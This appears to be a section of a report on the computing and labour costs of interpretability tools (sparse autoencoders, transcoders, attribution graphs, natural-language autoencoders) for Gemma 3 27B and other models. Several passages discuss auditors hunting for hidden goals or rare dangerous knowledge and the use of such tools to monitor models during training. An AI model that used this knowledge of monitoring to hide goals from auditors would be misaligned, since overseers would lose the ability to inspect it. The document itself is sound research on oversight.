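Two rules of thumb cover most of the computing. Running a model on a text (a forward pass) takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because computing the gradients takes twice as many operations as the forward pass and comes on top of it:

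forward pass = 2 × N × T

training = 6 × N × T

N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters the model uses on each token. The rules leave out attention's comparisons between tokens, which matter mainly in long texts.

An H100 GPU can in theory perform about 990 trillion operations per second, but real programs reach only part of that speed. At 400 trillion operations per second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum, one GPU-hour amounts to 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.

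An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and an H200 for $6.88 on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H200 has the same peak speed but more and faster memory, so at more than twice the price it makes sense mainly for jobs that run short of memory on an H100.

These prices are uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported in mid-October that an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of computing power, which could lower prices further.

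### A budget for Gemma 3 27B

Google has released free dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B, and Anthropic has released a free NLA. The budget below is for making both from scratch, as researchers would have to for a new model of the same size.

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 entries. The budget gives each layer 262,144 features, the larger of the two sizes that McDougall and colleagues trained for every layer. It assumes 8 billion training tokens, which is what Google DeepMind used for dictionaries of this size in its first release, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports. Recording the activations then takes:

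2 × 27 billion × 8 billion = 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations = 300 GPU-hours = $885

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one encoder vector and one decoder vector per feature, or 2 × 5,376 × 262,144 = 2.82 billion parameters. Training it takes:

6 × 2.82 billion × 8 billion = 1.35 × 10²⁰ operations = 94 GPU-hours = $277

For a single layer, running Gemma therefore takes three times as much compute as training the dictionary. A researcher who needs only the middle layer can stop each run there, which halves the compute for running Gemma. Covering all 62 layers means training 62 dictionaries but running Gemma over the text only once, because a single pass can record the activations from every layer.

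| Item | GPU-hours | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | 300 | $885 | Calculated |
| SAE on one layer | 94 | $277 | Calculated |
| SAEs on the other 61 layers | 5,731 | $16,907 | Calculated |
| Transcoders on all 62 layers | 5,825 | $17,184 | Calculated |
| Labels for a million features, with tests | None | $6,080 | Published price |
| One attribution graph | 3 | $21 | Published time, different study |
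| NLA for one layer, reinforcement learning | 576 | $1,699 | Published time |
| NLA for one layer, summaries for the warm start | None | $1,500 | Calculated |
| Total | 12,529 | $44,553 | |

"Calculated" means the figure comes from arithmetic, not from a developer's accounts. The label price comes from Paulo and colleagues and covers a label and a test on 100 passages. The NLA time comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and the cost of summaries assumes 100,000 summaries at 1.5 cents each. The graph needs the transcoders. Its own cost is a rough estimate based on one circuit, which took about 3 H200-hours in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026).

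A million labels cover only about four of the 62 SAEs. Labelling all 16 million SAE features would cost about $99,000, more than twice the rest of the budget. Labelling features only when they turn up in an investigation would be much cheaper.

Google trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens, which by the training rule takes:

6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion = 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations = 1.6 million GPU-hours = $4.6 million

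Google used its own chips, so the dollar figure is only for comparison. The interpretability budget is about 1 per cent of it.

### Why real projects cost more

The training rule matches published figures better than the forward rule does. For the two cross-layer transcoders for which Ameisen and colleagues estimated compute, the training rule gives 278 and 5,040 GPU-hours, and their estimates were about a quarter lower, at 210 and 3,844. For Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking, which uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters on each token, the forward rule gives 133 GPU-hours, but Goodfire needed about 480. Recording activations also requires copying a great deal of data out of the processors, which the forward rule leaves out.

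At two bytes per entry, storing one layer's activations over 8 billion tokens takes 86 terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them for a month costs $1,720, about twice as much as running Gemma again. All 62 layers would take 5.3 petabytes and cost about $107,000 a month. A team on a small budget should therefore train its dictionaries while the model runs, or repeat the run for a few layers at a time.

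Trial runs can cost more than the final training run. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, training a transcoder on a single layer usually took about 3 hours on one H200. The runs and searches for good settings on one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours, as long as a hundred such runs. A hundred full runs on one layer of the 27-billion-parameter model would cost about $27,700, which is more than training one SAE for every layer. Teams can save most of this money by testing settings on a smaller model or with fewer tokens, if the best settings carry over.

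A public release also has to include many dictionaries, because its users have different needs. For each layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, McDougall and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE and two kinds of transcoder (one with an extra direct connection from input to output and one without), each in two sizes and at two levels of sparsity. That makes 20 dictionaries per layer and 1,240 in all, not counting those for the chat model. By the formula above, the half that are larger would take about 58,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 4 per cent of Gemma's training. The need for so many versions helps explain why the first Gemma Scope used about 15 per cent as much computing as went into Gemma 2 9B.

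Using fewer tokens lowers the cost more than any other change, because recording and training costs are both proportional to the number of tokens. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* trained some of its own SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 50 million tokens, 1/160 of the number in the budget. With that many tokens, an SAE for one layer of Gemma 3 27B would cost about $7.

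*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes training transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B on 32 H200s, with 10 billion tokens available. The loss had mostly levelled off after about 4,000 steps, which is only about 16 million tokens if the batch size of 4,096 counts tokens.

A flat loss curve is weak evidence that the dictionary is finished, though. Rare concepts contribute little to the average loss, and one that appears once in 10 million tokens would appear only about five times in 50 million. The $7 dictionary may be good enough for a study of common grammar, but an auditor looking for rare and dangerous knowledge should not rely on it.

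### How each cost grows

In the table, d is the width of the residual stream, F the number of features, L the number of layers, and P the length of a prompt or transcript in tokens.

| Expense | Approximate size | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | 2 × N × T | Model size, training tokens |
| SAE or transcoder for one layer | 12 × d × F × T | Stream width, features, training tokens |
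| Cross-layer transcoder | 3 × L × d × F × T | Layers, stream width, features, training tokens |
| Labels | Price × F | Features |
| Attribution graph | 2 × N × P × active features | Model size, layers, square of prompt length |
| NLA explanations of every token | 2 × N × 500 × P | Model size, transcript length |

The cost of an SAE depends on the width of the model's residual stream, which grows much more slowly than the parameter count. Kimi K2 Thinking has 37 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, but its residual stream is only a third wider, at 7,168 entries. An SAE for Kimi with the same number of features and training tokens would therefore cost only a third more. In practice it would probably need more features, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more of them to reach the same error.

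Cross-layer transcoders become expensive as models get deeper. Each feature writes to every later layer, so if each layer keeps the same number of features, doubling the layers roughly quadruples the parameters. McDougall and colleagues wrote code that skips inactive features, so computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also initialized their multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones and left out features in later layers that duplicated earlier ones. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. A cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 27B would take 8,300 to 10,900 GPU-hours and cost $25,000 to $32,000 if it used the 5 million features and 3 billion tokens that Ameisen and colleagues assumed for Gemma 2 9B.

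The computing needed for a graph grows with the square of the prompt's length because a longer prompt activates more features and each backward pass covers more tokens. If each token activates 100 features per layer, a 20-token prompt has 124,000 active features. The formula gives less than six minutes on one H100 for this prompt, so most of the published 3 hours probably went on other steps. A 2,000-token prompt would need 10,000 times as much computing, or about 930 GPU-hours.

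The choice between an SAE and an NLA depends largely on how many texts it will be used to read. Setting up a labelled SAE for one layer of Gemma costs about $2,800, and setting up an NLA costs about $3,200. Running Gemma over a 10,000-token transcript to see which SAE features are active takes just over a second and costs about a tenth of a cent. Explaining every token of the transcript with the NLA costs at least $0.55 in computing, and probably several dollars, because processors are much less efficient when they generate text than when they read it. The difference is trivial for ten transcripts, but a million would cost about $1,100 with the SAE and at least $550,000 with the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that SAEs or probes might be cheap enough to monitor a model throughout its training.

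### Reuse on the next version

Developers often release several versions of a model that share the same pretraining, and the tools for one version usually work on the others. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the base models' SAEs and trained them further on conversations, using public collections of user prompts and replies that Gemma had written. This converged faster than training new SAEs, and it lets researchers compare each feature with its counterpart in the base model. Earlier work at DeepMind had found that most features need no replacement.

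Labels can also carry over from a base model to its chat version. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando labelled a feature of Gemma 2 2B as a response to Spanish or Hispanic language and culture. When they strengthened it in the base model, the model continued "Hello, my name is" with Carlos, who was going to study at the University of Costa Rica, instead of Michael from the University of Iowa. In the chat version, the same change made the model recommend "España" for a holiday instead of Italy. This is one feature in a small model, but reusing its label in the chat version required no new labelling.

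NLAs also seem to keep working after the model they explain is fine-tuned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start the NLA for a production Claude model from an early stage of that model's post-training, and it appears to work on the pretrained model and other versions too. They did not study this carefully, but the secret-word experiments in the section on NLAs support it. A developer can therefore begin training an NLA before the model is finished.

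Before reusing a tool, a researcher can measure how well it reconstructs the new version's activations. Running Gemma over 10 million tokens for this test costs about $1. A large drop in the fraction of variance explained would show that the tool needs more training. A small drop is less conclusive, because a fine-tuned model may have learned one new thing that hardly affects the average. An auditor usually wants to find that new thing, and a dictionary trained before the fine-tuning may have no feature for it.

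Little of this helps with a model pretrained from scratch. Training starts from random numbers, so even with the same architecture and data, a direction that meant "France" in the old model has no particular meaning in the new one. Researchers have to make the recording, dictionaries, labels and NLA again, but they keep their software, test prompts, texts and experience of which settings work.

A method can also work less well on a new architecture. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that transcoders for Gemma 2 2B performed worse relative to SAEs than earlier work on GPT-2 small had suggested. The paper gives several possible explanations. Transcoders may work less well on larger or more modern models, such as those with gated MLP layers, the paper's improved type of SAE may have raised the standard for comparison, or one of the two research teams may have made a programming error. A team moving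 to a new architecture will probably need to spend time finding the cause of such results.

### Calendar time and expert reading

The 12,529 GPU-hours in the budget would take about eight days on 64 GPUs. Labelling can also be done in days if enough calls run at once. The agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando takes about three minutes per feature, so labelling a million features would take 5.6 years one at a time, but two days with a thousand agents in parallel.

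Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, although the technical paper is dated September. That is much longer than the eight days of computing in the budget. A release of that size needs far more computing than the budget allows, but it also needs engineering. McDougall and colleagues had to split the weights of their multi-layer dictionaries across many devices, limit the data sent between them, and then evaluate the results. An auditor with a few weeks before a model's release needs to have working software already.

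After set-up, paying experts to read the results costs more than computing them, and more processors would hardly shorten the reading. If an expert charges $100 an hour, three hours of reading an attribution graph costs $300, about 15 times the cost of computing it. At 12 hours per useful explanation (see the section on attribution graphs), a hundred explanations would cost $120,000, nearly three times the whole budget for Gemma.

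AI agents can do some of the work, but even for a quick neuron search in a small Python model, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando first had to write 1,600 prompts in 16 categories, such as import statements and single-quoted strings. The agent needs these categories because it looks for neurons that distinguish one category from the rest.

This is why the agent missed one of the known neurons, which fires on both kinds of quotation mark and so does not separate the categories. It missed another because that neuron showed up only in a measurement the agent did not take. Someone who did not already know the answer would have had no sign that these two were missing.

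The agent also produces many false leads. In a search for features that mark a family of languages, it proposed between 571 and 3,394 candidates per family, and an automated judge kept only 0.2 to 4 per cent of them. Discarding candidates automatically takes little effort, but an expert still has to decide whether the remaining ones explain anything about the model's behaviour.

### Closed weights

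Every item in the budget requires access to the model's weights, or at least its activations. For the main commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, only the developers have that access. An outsider with $45,000 can make a full set of dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B but cannot extract any features from Claude. Ordinary commercial access returns text, which is enough for behavioural tests. Users can also prefill the start of an answer where the provider allows it.

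Outsiders therefore have to rely on what developers publish, or study open models and hope that the results apply to closed ones. They also cannot easily check developers' claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for open models, so others could measure how often those NLAs produce made-up details, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that measurement on the NLA for Opus 4.6.

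Running an open-weight model can still require expensive hardware. Gemma 3 27B takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on one H100, but Kimi K2 Thinking needs a machine with eight GPUs. Rental alone currently costs $23.60 an hour for eight H100s and $55 for eight H200s.

### Building interpretability into the model

A developer can also do the extra work during training, by making a model that is easier to understand. OpenAI trains its weight-sparse transformers with most of the weights forced to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and a circuit has few connections to trace. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used one of these models for their Python experiment and did not need a second model. Its neurons separated the categories much more sharply than SAE features usually do, often by a factor of ten.

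Weight sparsity wastes computation because processors multiply whole tables of numbers, zeros included. If only one weight in a hundred is not zero, an ordinary processor does about a hundred operations for each one that affects the result, during training and every time someone uses the model. The model in the Python experiment has 12 layers with 4,096 neurons each and was trained only on code, so it is weak evidence of what a sparse general assistant would cost. Its neurons were also not completely clear, since the agent's descriptions of 14 of them predicted their activity correctly 75 per cent of the time on average.

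Guide Labs has tried a cheaper approach on a larger model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and learns to fill in masked tokens instead of only predicting the next one. Just before the unembedding, an extra module splits the model's activation into three parts:

activation = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

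The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000. The company built it by having software tag millions of documents and merge similar tags, and a trained annotator then marked the concepts in over a trillion tokens of text. The model learns the unknown concepts during training to cover what the library leaves out. Because the unembedding only multiplies and adds, each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. If the known concepts contribute 3 points to a score, the unknown ones 1.5 and the remainder 0.5, the concepts together account for 90 per cent of the score.

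Training Steerling on its 1.35 trillion tokens takes 45,000 GPU-hours by the training rule, or about $133,000. The module makes up 4 per cent of the model's parameters, so its share is about 1,800 GPU-hours, not counting the work of annotating the text. Adding an SAE to each of the 32 layers of an ordinary model of this size after it has been trained would take about 2,400 GPU-hours. Computing costs are therefore not a strong reason to prefer either approach.

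The module's effect on capability is harder to judge. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Steerling would probably score lower even without the module because it was trained with less computing, so this comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect. Madsen and colleagues also ran a fairer test, training models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing. They found that the module reduced performance by a small, fixed amount across that range. If this holds for much larger models, developers would lose little capability by adding such a module, but the largest model in the study is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

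The exact decomposition covers only the final step. The earlier layers are an ordinary transformer, so Steerling can show that a concept raised a word's score but not how the earlier layers computed that concept. An auditor would still need circuits to trace that computation. A hidden goal might also be missing from the library. It would then be among the unknown concepts, which need labels like any other learned feature. Steerling also uses similarity to retrieve training texts related to an answer, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that these texts caused the answer.
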